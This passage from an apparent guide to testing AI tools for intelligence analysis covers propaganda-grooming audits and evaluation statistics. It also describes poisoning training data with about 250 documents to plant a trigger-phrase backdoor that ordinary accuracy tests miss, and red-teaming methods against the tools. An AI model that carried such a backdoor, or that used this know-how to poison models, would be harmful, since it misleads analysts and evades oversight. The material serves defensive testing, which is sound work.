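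The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards and for not publishing the full set or its marking rules. They also say it mixed repeated falsehoods with ones the chatbots had flagged. NewsGuard's breakdown does separate the two, but outsiders can't check how it sorted them. The choice of questions probably explains only part of the gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, and even if all 21 bad answers had come from those five, their rate would have been 13 percent (21 of 160). The studies also differed in their chatbots, dates and marking.

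The researchers attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda sites to data voids, subjects on which reputable sources have published little. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as those about details that only Pravda sites had reported, rather than questions about well-known falsehoods that the press had already debunked. They argue that if grooming had worked broadly, citations should have appeared for both kinds of question. They conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter this material.

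That conclusion is less comforting for an intelligence agency, whose analysts often ask narrow questions about poorly covered subjects. The two explanations can also both be true. An opponent who publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids even without planning to, and the researchers accept that someone could create a void on purpose. John Mark Dougan, who promotes the strategy, told Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to Sadeghi and Blachez. But his claim is weak evidence that the strategy works, because Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, according to the peer-reviewed audit.

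Neither audit had a proper control, because nobody outside the companies can run the chatbots on a web without Pravda sites. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found that almost one-fifth of chatbot answers in its own tests cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and that this happened more often when the question leaned towards Russia. It concluded that limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale. An agency testing its own tool can include such a control by copying the store, adding a set of Pravda articles to one copy, and running the same questions on both.

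The audit's details on flagging are also worth copying. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a falsehood, about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Testers need a rule for such answers because they neither repeat the falsehood nor properly warn the reader. When the audit compared repeated answers to the same question, Gemini's differed on whether they supported a false claim in 17 percent of comparisons, against 3 or 4 percent for the other chatbots.

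The chatbots in these audits are well over a year old. In January 2026, the research group Policy Genome published a more recent test, in which it asked six chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT and Russia's Alice, seven questions about Russian disinformation. Euronews (2026) reports that the language of the question affected how likely the answer was to contain propaganda. Seven questions are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is a good reason for an agency to run planted-document tests in every language its analysts use.

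### Poisoned training documents

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest public experiment on poisoned training data in 2025. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents when a model learns from more data.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models,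 those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

The experiment also shows how to use a control run. The researchers gave each model the same 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger phrase, then compared the outputs by perplexity, a measure of how improbable each successive word is, which rises sharply for gibberish. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text, and the trigger raised the poisoned models' perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have detected the poisoning.

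In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The researchers also tested the model on inputs without the trigger, measuring how often it stayed in English (clean accuracy), and on phrases that resembled the trigger. The model behaved normally in both tests. A tester who doesn't know the exact trigger is therefore unlikely to find a backdoor by chance.

Anthropic warns that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though extra training on clean text slowly weakened it. An attacker would also have to get the poisoned documents into a developer's training data.

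DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for evidence that propagandists have managed this. DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentences of known articles to see whether it could complete them. The model reproduced almost word for word a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The Russian state outlet RT had published the story, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times.

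DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". Its evidence supports this for the RT article and for a Chinese state broadcaster's press release, but not for Pravda, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, but Llama could not complete any that DFRLab tried, so a page's presence in the archive does not mean a model can recite it. Even a model that can recite an article may not repeat its claims when asked a plain question.

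DFRLab cites the 250-document result as a reason for alarm, but that experiment tested a different kind of attack, using a made-up trigger phrase that no clean document contradicts. Many documents contradict a false story about Ukraine, so changing a model's ordinary answers on a well-covered subject like that probably takes far more than 250 documents. It might take few on an obscure subject, but nobody appears to have measured how many.

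Falsehoods can also come from the developer's choices. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Testers can look for slants, whatever their origin, by disconnecting the document store and asking the tool about 50 or so known propaganda claims. Any claim it then repeats came from the model. Asking another developer's model the same questions provides a rough control, though both models may have been trained on the same web pages.

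### Fixed lists of attacks and standing red teams

Most agencies will start with a fixed list of perhaps 200 known attacks, which software runs against the tool. The success rate on such a list tends to fall over time even if the tool becomes no safer against new attacks. Developers can train their models to resist published attacks, and the agency's staff will adjust the tool until the listed ones fail, while attackers move on to others. An agency that relied on such a list would have measured an 11 percent success rate for attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when a determined attacker could reach 81 percent.

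Reusing attacks that worked on other models also has limits. In the competition that CAISI analysed, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. Testing a strong model with attacks that succeeded against a weak one may therefore reveal little about how well the strong model resists attack.

A standing red team keeps looking for attacks on the tool with its current model, store and filters. Its members can study why an attack failed and change it, as a real opponent would. They should develop attacks on one set of tasks and measure the success rate on another, as CAISI's staff did. Anyone the agency allows to do this work should use a separate copy of the tool, so that no forged report reaches an analyst.

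If the red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1 percent, but only for attacks like those 300. A foreign intelligence service with 20 specialists and six months would try different attacks, and no formula converts the red team's success rate into the service's. A report of a low rate should therefore give the size and skill of the red team, the time it had, the number of attempts, and what it knew about the tool. A manager can learn much more from "no successes in 300 attempts by two people who had five days and could read the tool's instructions" than from "0 percent".

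Fixed lists of attacks are still useful because they are quick to run. Software can run 200 stored attacks overnight after every update, while a red team might need weeks to try as many. If four attacks succeeded in August and 31 succeed after a September update, the update has almost certainly weakened a defence, although a rise from four to seven could be chance. The agency can add every successful red-team attack to the list and keep the old ones, since an update can bring back a weakness that the supplier fixed a year ago. A tool that fails these tests is not ready for use, and passing them shows only that it is ready for red-team testing.

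## Telling a real change in performance from chance

A rise from four successful attacks to seven could be chance, and so could a small fall in accuracy. Suppose the invented tool scored 86 percent in September and 83 percent in October. Before anyone blames the supplier, the testers need to know how much the score could vary by chance alone.

### The margin around a single score

The 500 test questions are a sample of everything analysts might ask. Another 500 of the same kind would include a few more hard questions, or a few less, and the score would differ slightly. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For answers marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

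√(share right × share wrong ÷ number of questions)

For the invented tool, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 500), or 1.55 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95 percent confidence interval, about 3 points either way. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the tool's true accuracy. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

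Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with the scores it got when it ran the test itself. For seven models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two scores differed by 0.2 to 2.8 points, and no gap was larger than one standard error. Chance could explain gaps of this size, so the comparison gives no grounds for accusing those developers of inflating their results.

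The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same report usually are not. Suppose the 500 questions come in groups of five from 100 reports. If each group always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 100 independent results, and the margin would be 6.8 points. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between results in a group, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the margin would be 4.5 points.

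Miller measured this effect with Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error was about three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. It was nearly twice as large on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only 10 percent larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Mistakes of this kind appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. At that rate, a published margin of 3 points could actually be 5 to 7.5 points.

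A tool's answers also vary between runs. Suppose the invented tool always gets 390 of the 500 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 80. It will average 86 percent, but it could easily score 85 percent on one run and 87 percent on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating these margins, one model's scores can vary between runs by more than the published gap between two models.

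Asking every question five times and averaging the results removes most of this variation, but the overall margin falls only from 3.0 points to 2.6, because the test still covers the same 500 questions. Asking 2,500 different questions once each would produce the same number of answers to mark but reduce the margin to about 1.4 points. Repeated runs are better when new questions are expensive or when the testers want to measure the variation itself.

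A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses each word. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove variation from the test, unless the agency will use the tool that way, because doing so changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. For example, a model that normally answers a true-or-false question correctly two times in three may answer it correctly every time at temperature zero, and the score will then overstate its accuracy in normal use. Answers can also still vary at temperature zero, because the supplier's computers process many requests together and small differences in the arithmetic can change a word.

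### These questions, or all questions like them

A score of 86 percent can describe the tool's performance on these 500 questions, or estimate its performance on the many similar questions that analysts will ask. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026).

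The best estimate of the tool's accuracy is usually about the same for the fixed 500 questions as for similar questions, but the margins differ. On the fixed questions, only variation between runs adds uncertainty, so the margin is about 1.8 points for one run and 0.8 for five. On similar questions, the margins are the 3.0 and 2.6 points above. An engineer can use the narrower margin to check whether last night's update broke anything, but a manager needs the wider one to tell a minister how often the tool is right.

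Keller and colleagues recommend a method that is common in other sciences but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model. A simple version gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them to p, the model's chance of a right answer:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 2.5 has a 92 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 62 percent chance on one of difficulty 2. The method assumes that the difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution and uses all the answers to estimate its spread. Testers can then calculate the average chance of success over that distribution, which includes questions nobody has written yet.

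The researchers compared the usual formula with the mixed model on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages. NIST's *New Report* summarises the results. On GPQA Diamond, both methods gave each language model a similar accuracy, but the mixed model gave a narrower margin of error for generalized accuracy. The usual formula's margins were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of language models clearly differed on the fixed questions, but the evidence was too weak to say that they would differ on similar questions.

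The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of the models averaged about 83 percent on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. The table questions varied more in difficulty, but the models' results on any one of them were more consistent. An agency with results like those for the tables can look for what the hard questions have in common, while one with results like those for the fallacies would learn more by asking each question several times.

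On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. Agencies that sort their questions by difficulty should therefore compare the ratings with real results.

The narrower margins depend on assumptions that may not hold. For example, a bell-shaped distribution may fit the invented tool's results badly, because the tool always gets most questions right and a few wrong. No formula can extend a result to different kinds of question. If all 500 questions came from reports on shipyards, the generalized accuracy applies only to questions from such reports.

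### Measuring consistency by itself

Two tools can have the same average accuracy even if one always fails on the same questions and the other fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton therefore score consistency separately. They run each task five times, calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results across tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds about half the time scores close to 0.

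Suppose two tools each succeed on 80 percent of questions on average. One always succeeds on the same 80 questions out of 100 and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on each question, so its consistency over many runs is 0.36. Princeton University pointed out in a letter to NIST that staff can find and deal with a fixed set of failures, but not when different tasks fail each time. If the first tool fails on reports in Korean, for example, an agency could tell analysts not to use it for them. Analysts using the second tool would need to check every answer equally carefully.

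The consistency score depends on the number of runs. A question with an even chance of success scores 0 in theory but averages 0.2 over five runs, because the results rarely split evenly. Testers should compare scores only when they come from the same number of runs.

Consistency was low for all 15 models in the Princeton tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. From run to run, the agents tended to take similar kinds of action but in a different order. Overall reliability, which combines consistency with robustness and the quality of the models' confidence estimates, improved slightly, mostly on simulated customer service and hardly at all on web research.

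The customer-service results come from only the 26 tasks with verified answers. An accuracy of 80 percent on 26 independent tasks would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so small differences between models on these tasks may be due to chance. The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark. They leave safety out of the overall score because a tool that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still have an excellent average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that tools that take actions or keep a memory also need tests of whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can control them.

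### Comparing two versions of a tool

In the example at the start of this section, the tool got 430 of 500 questions right in September and 415 in October. If the two tests used different questions, the standard error of the difference is √(1.55² + 1.68²), or 2.3 points. The margin of error on the 3-point fall is then 4.5 points, so the new version could be slightly better.

If both versions answered the same questions, the testers can compare them question by question. Suppose 30 answers went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The other 455 results did not change, so the difficulty of those questions cancels out. The fall is still 3 points, but the margin of error shrinks to 2.6 points, and chance is now an unlikely explanation. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra questions.

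Some answers will change even without an update. Two runs of the invented tool would differ on about 40 of the 500 questions, because the tool has an even chance of answering 80 of them correctly, and each of those 80 has a 50 percent chance of coming out differently the second time. About 20 answers should change from right to wrong and about 20 from wrong to right. Testers should therefore pay more attention to the imbalance between the two kinds of change than to the total. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a useful safeguard. It first compares a model with itself, and a significant difference in that comparison means something is wrong with the procedure.

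Testers should decide how many questions they need before they start. A common standard is 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means that the test would detect a real fall of the chosen size four times in five, and would report a difference in only 5 percent of cases where none existed. The number of questions needed for each version is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ d²

where d is the fall to detect and V is the variance of the difference for a single question. For a fall from 86 to 83 percent, d is 0.03. The table gives the result for separate questions and for shared questions on which 6 percent of answers become wrong and 3 percent become right.

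| | V | Questions for each version | Power with only 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.86 × 0.14 + 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.2615 | About 2,280 | 26% |
| The same questions | 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891 | About 780 | 61% |

An agency that tests each version on a separate set of 500 questions would miss a 3-point fall about three times in four. For shared questions, Miller reaches a similar number from a different example. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions if scores vary continuously between 0 and 1, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Repeated runs help when answers vary a lot. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times reduces the smallest difference that testers can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

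A difference that is not significant does not prove that the versions are equally good. Suppose 20 answers had become wrong and 15 right. The fall would be 1 point, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the new version could be up to 3.3 points worse. If managers had decided in advance to reject a fall of 3 points or more, the testers could not yet approve the new version. They would need to test more questions until the interval excluded a fall of that size.

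### False alarms from weekly tests

Suppose the testers run a fresh test every week and investigate whenever the score differs significantly from 86 percent at the 5 percent level. If the tool never changes, chance alone will produce about 2.6 alarms a year (52 × 0.05), and the probability of at least one is 93 percent. Testing ten separate scores each week, such as one for each region, would produce about 26 alarms a year. After a few pointless investigations, staff will probably start to ignore the alarms.

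Requiring a much larger difference solves that problem but makes the test slow to find small declines, because it judges each week's result separately. Four consecutive scores of around 83.5 percent are far stronger evidence of a decline than one such score. A cumulative-sum chart, used in manufacturing since the 1950s, combines the evidence from successive weeks. ISO's standard *Control charts* covers the method, which is suited to detecting small or moderate shifts and also works with yes-or-no outcomes.

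The invented tool's chart uses 500 fresh questions a week, a target of 86 percent, and an allowance of 1.5 points for ordinary variation. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the standard formula for detecting a rise. Turned round to detect a fall, it is

new total = old total + (86 − this week's score) − 1.5

If the result is below zero, the testers reset it to zero so that a good month can't offset a later decline and hide it. They investigate when the total passes 7.8 points. In the table, the tool's true accuracy falls to 83 percent after week 2.

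| Week | Score | Added to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% | −2.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 82.0% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 84.4% | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 82.6% | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 83.4% | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 82.0% | 2.5 | 9.3 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the sixth week after the fall, which is about average. A lasting 3-point fall adds 1.5 points to the total in a typical week. A separate weekly test would have given an alarm in week 4, but the testers could not have distinguished it from that year's two or three false alarms. The chart also shows roughly when the change happened. The total was last at zero in week 1, so the testers should first check what happened in the following two weeks.

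The allowance is half the fall the agency wants to detect. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a chart with this allowance detects a shift of that size faster than any other chart of its type with the same false alarm rate.

The best alarm limit depends on whether the questions are independent or come in groups. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a help page for statistical software, gives a default limit of five standard deviations and an allowance of half a standard deviation. The 7.8-point limit here is also about five standard errors, but the allowance is nearly one standard error, so this chart raises alarms much less readily. If the questions are independent, its false alarms should be centuries apart, while a 4-point limit would detect the fall in three or four weeks and give a false alarm about once a decade. If the questions come in groups and the standard error is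 2.3 points, as in the earlier example, the 4-point limit would give a false alarm about once a year and the 7.8-point limit about once in eight years.

The larger problem is producing enough questions. At the earlier rate of two expert hours per question, 500 new questions a week would occupy about 25 people full time. Software can generate simple fact-finding questions, as it did for GeopoliticalQA, but other kinds need monitoring more. With 100 questions a week, the limit would have to rise to about 17 points to keep false alarms to one a decade, and the chart would take about 11 weeks to detect the same fall.

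A target based on a single test of 500 questions could be wrong by 3 points. A tool whose true accuracy had always been 84.5 percent could then trigger a false alarm on the chart within a year. Setting the target from the average of the first eight weeks would reduce its margin of error to about 1 point.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes similar charts for AI in medicine. Settings that work for one model may not suit another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a cumulative-sum rule on GPT-4o mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected the planted drift in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. An agency that changes its model should set a new target and a new limit.

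### Finding out what changed

An alarm means that the score has fallen, but the tool itself may be no worse. Besides the causes of drift already described, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in who uses the tool. The judge that marks the answers can also change. To separate these causes, testers need a frozen copy of the document store and an anchor set, which is a group of questions they repeat unchanged.

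| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model update or new settings | Run the anchor set on the frozen store | The score falls although the questions and documents are the same |
| Changed document store | Run the anchor set on the frozen store and the live one | The score falls only on the live store |
| Changed questions | Compare the anchor set with recent questions, task by task | The anchor score is steady but the score on recent questions falls |
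| Changed judge | Mark stored answers again | The same answers get different marks |

The judge is the easiest of these to check, because the tool doesn't have to answer anything again. The testers have the current judge re-mark the September answers and compare the new marks with the old ones. They can prevent most changes in the judge's marking by freezing its model and instructions. If the supplier withdraws the model, the testers should have the old and new judges mark the same answers for a few weeks before the switch.

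A change in the mix of questions can look like a decline in the tool. The invented tool's 86 percent accuracy depends on fact-finding, its best task, making up 70 percent of requests. If a crisis cuts that share to 50 percent, with summaries and conflicting reports making up 25 percent each, accuracy falls to 80.5 percent even though the tool is no worse at any task. Analysts still get more wrong answers, so the agency may need more checking, but switching models would help only if the new one handled conflicting reports better.

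Anchor questions should name a date, as in "Was the main dock open on 20 April?", so that their answers stay the same. Testers should hide the anchor set, like any held-out set, from the staff who adjust the tool. But they should not replace its questions as they usually would, at least until they have run the new set alongside the old one for a while.

Sometimes the supplier updates the model in the same week that staff load a new collection of reports. If the old model is still available, the testers can run the anchor set on all four combinations of model (old or new) and store (old or new). The fall might appear only when both are new, for example because the new model handles the new reports' layout badly.

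Telling a real change from chance requires records of how each test was run. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record the model's version and provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompts and all the settings. They should also keep full logs of the tool's answers and the judge's decisions, and label each run so that nobody mistakes a trial run for a final result. They should number each version of the test, changing the major number for a new design and the minor number for additions. The guidance concerns models, so an agency also has to record the state of its document store, search index and search settings.

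Two providers can run the same model with noticeably different results, so the model's name isn't enough to identify the system being tested. One provider may accept shorter documents or store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, and a provider can also change its set-up without changing the model's name. The International Network recommends a small trial run first, to check that the scores roughly match those published by the developer or others. An agency can run the same check with its own anchor set whenever it suspects an unannounced change. The contract determines how far a supplier must announce its changes.

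Test results also go out of date because better models keep appearing. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability. GPT-4 led that index for almost a year, but between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and new leaders stayed ahead for a median of about seven weeks. The invented tool's chart takes nearly that long to detect a 3-point fall. Some of the lead changes may not be real, since Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a new lead. In its June data, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, with confidence intervals more than 10 points wide. An agency doesn't need to replace its model that often, but last year's comparison of suppliers is a poor basis for choosing one now.

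### Checking a sample of live answers

A test set contains only the kinds of question its writers thought of. If analysts start asking the tool to compare two translations of a speech, the anchor score and the weekly chart could both stay at 86 percent even if half of those comparisons are wrong. A NIST report published in March 2026 describes a growing need to monitor AI systems after deployment, in government as well as business.

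The simplest method is to pick answers at random from the tool's logs each week and have experts check them against the reports. A sample of 100 answers gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and combining four weeks' samples reduces it to about 3.4. The sample should include answers that the analyst ignored or abandoned halfway, because these may be worse than the rest.

The agency should not let users choose the sample. Suppose the tool gives 2,000 answers in a week and 280 are wrong. Analysts press a "report a problem" button for 60 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. Of the 80 reported answers, 75 percent are wrong, but the 60 confirmed errors are only 3 percent of all answers. Neither figure is close to the true error rate of 14 percent. The 220 unreported errors also differ in kind from the reported ones, because an analyst can't report a missing document without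 knowing that it exists. A rise in reports could mean that the tool is getting worse, or that someone reminded the analysts about the button.

These reports are still worth reading because they can reveal a new kind of failure within hours, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Experts' time is limited, so testers may want to concentrate on the riskiest answers. This is sound if they divide the answers into groups by risk, choose at random within each group, and weight each group's error rate by its share of all answers. Suppose 1,600 of the week's answers are routine and 400 deal with conflicting reports, and experts check 50 of each. They find 4 errors in the routine answers (8 percent) and 19 in the conflicting-report answers (38 percent). The overall error rate is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 38 = 14 percent. Without the weighting, 23 errors in 100 checked answers would give 23 percent.

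A model judge can extend a small expert sample if the testers correct for the judge's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a method that combines a few human marks with many from a model. Partway through, the researchers switched abruptly to harder questions that the small deployed model could not answer, and the combined method gave an alarm sooner on average. A slow decline in an agency's tool would probably be harder to detect.

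When experts confirm an error in a live answer, the testers can turn the request into a new test question, with a second expert checking the reference answer as usual. The testers should keep these questions out of the anchor set and the weekly sample. The tool has already failed all of them, so adding them to either would lower the score even if the tool had not changed.

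## Measuring analysts and the tool together

Experts who check a sample of a tool's live answers can estimate how often the tool is wrong, but not how often the finished report is wrong, because an analyst may correct the tool's errors, accept them or add new ones while writing the report.

Suppose a tool gets 10 percent of its statements wrong and its users catch 60 percent of those errors, which leaves 4 percent of the statements wrong. The agency then buys a better tool that gets only 5 percent wrong. Because its users seldom find a mistake, they check less and catch only 20 percent of the errors, so 4 percent of the statements are still wrong. If they had kept catching 60 percent of the errors, only 2 percent of the statements would have remained wrong.

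Analysts can also turn a correct statement into a wrong one. If e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of errors that analysts correct, and b is the share of correct statements that they spoil, then

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × b

The table adds some spoiled statements to the example, on the assumption that the suspicious users of the older tool change more text.

| Per 1,000 statements | Older tool | Better tool |
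|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the tool writes them | 100 | 50 |
| Corrected by analysts | 60 | 10 |
| Errors that remain | 40 | 40 |
| Correct statements that analysts spoil | 18 | 5 |
| Wrong in the finished reports | 58 | 45 |

The better tool now gives better results overall, although its users catch far fewer errors. An agency therefore needs to measure all three quantities. It should count an error as caught only if the analyst removes it or replaces it with something true.

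### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is psychologists' term for over-reliance on a machine. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's advice when they should believe it.

Automation bias and automation aversion have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003, and that established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot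 the aircraft down. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) uses this case to argue that aversion can do as much harm as bias.

They also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. That is some reason to expect catch rates to fall as tools improve, as in the example of the two tools, though the example's fall from 60 to 20 percent is invented.

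Horowitz and Kahn tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people who knew a little more and fell to 16 percent among those who knew most.

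This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make analysts more credulous. The evidence is indirect, because the curve combines right and wrong advice, and switching is a fault only when the advice is wrong. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study (2022). The table gives the results for the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

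| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this but do not claim to have shown it. The cadets were also better at the task, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores.

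The last row probably overstates aversion. The paper describes these trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it counts 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, almost exactly the number of easy trials with any AI advice (about 520 and 1,580). If the count includes advice that agreed with the first answer, many people counted as rejecting correct advice had already answered correctly, and some counted as rejecting wrong advice may have kept a wrong answer that matched the AI's. Anyone running such a test should record the person's first answer, the tool's answer and the final answer, and report each combination separately.

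Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when testing was described as still under way (8.5 percent against 4.6). The advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the label alone made the cadets more willing to change their minds. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement, and in practice it would be if the label were accurate. But an agency that tells its analysts a tool has passed its tests may also lead them to catch fewer of the tool's errors.

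### When people and AI do worse together

An analyst and a tool together can also do worse than one of them working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI.

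People may still have done better with AI than without it. If analysts alone get 70 percent of questions right, the tool alone gets 90 and the two together get 80, the tool has helped the analysts, but they have overruled it too often. The choice of baseline may explain why other research is more encouraging. For example, a British study of intelligence assessment cites decades of research in which statistical aids reliably improved people's decisions.

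In the British experiment with medical scenarios, people who consulted the models did far worse than the models alone, which fits the pattern of losses.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to analysts using current language models. The medical experiment used models that are now old, and the cadets in 2025 received scripted advice. In both aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst who starts from a finished draft has no earlier answer to defend, and may rely on the draft more.

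### A trial an agency could run

An agency can measure its own catch rate with a randomised trial. For example, testers could choose 150 old files whose contents experts know well, and recruit 30 analysts. Two analysts would write separate assessments of each file, one using the tool and the other using the ordinary search system instead. Each analyst would assess ten files, five with the tool and five without, assigned at random. If analysts chose for themselves, they might use the tool only on easy files, which would make it look more effective than it is.

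Before the trial, the tool drafts an assessment of every file, and experts remove the errors they find. The testers then plant one known error in each of 120 drafts and leave the other 30 as they are, to measure how often analysts wrongly change a correct draft. This averages 0.8 errors per draft, the same as a tool that makes 40 claims per summary, 2 percent of them unsupported. The rate matters because analysts who find a mistake on every page will start checking everything, and the trial will overstate how many errors they catch in ordinary work.

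The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. In the Velmark file, testers could wrongly cite Report A for the cranes, say the welders had been recalled when this was only planned, or delete everything that came from Report C. The table shows invented results for these three kinds of error.

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Share of the tool's real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
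| Wrong citation | 40 | 32 | 80% | 20% |
| Missing caveat | 40 | 22 | 55% | 30% |
| Missing report | 40 | 6 | 15% | 50% |

The analysts caught 60 of the 120 errors, or 50 percent. But half of this tool's real errors are missing reports, which analysts rarely notice. Weighting the catch rate for each type of error by that type's share of real errors gives 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.5 × 15 = 40 percent. The margin of error on the 50 percent is about 9 points if the errors are independent. It rises to about 12 points if results for the same analyst have a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible because some people open every source and others open none.

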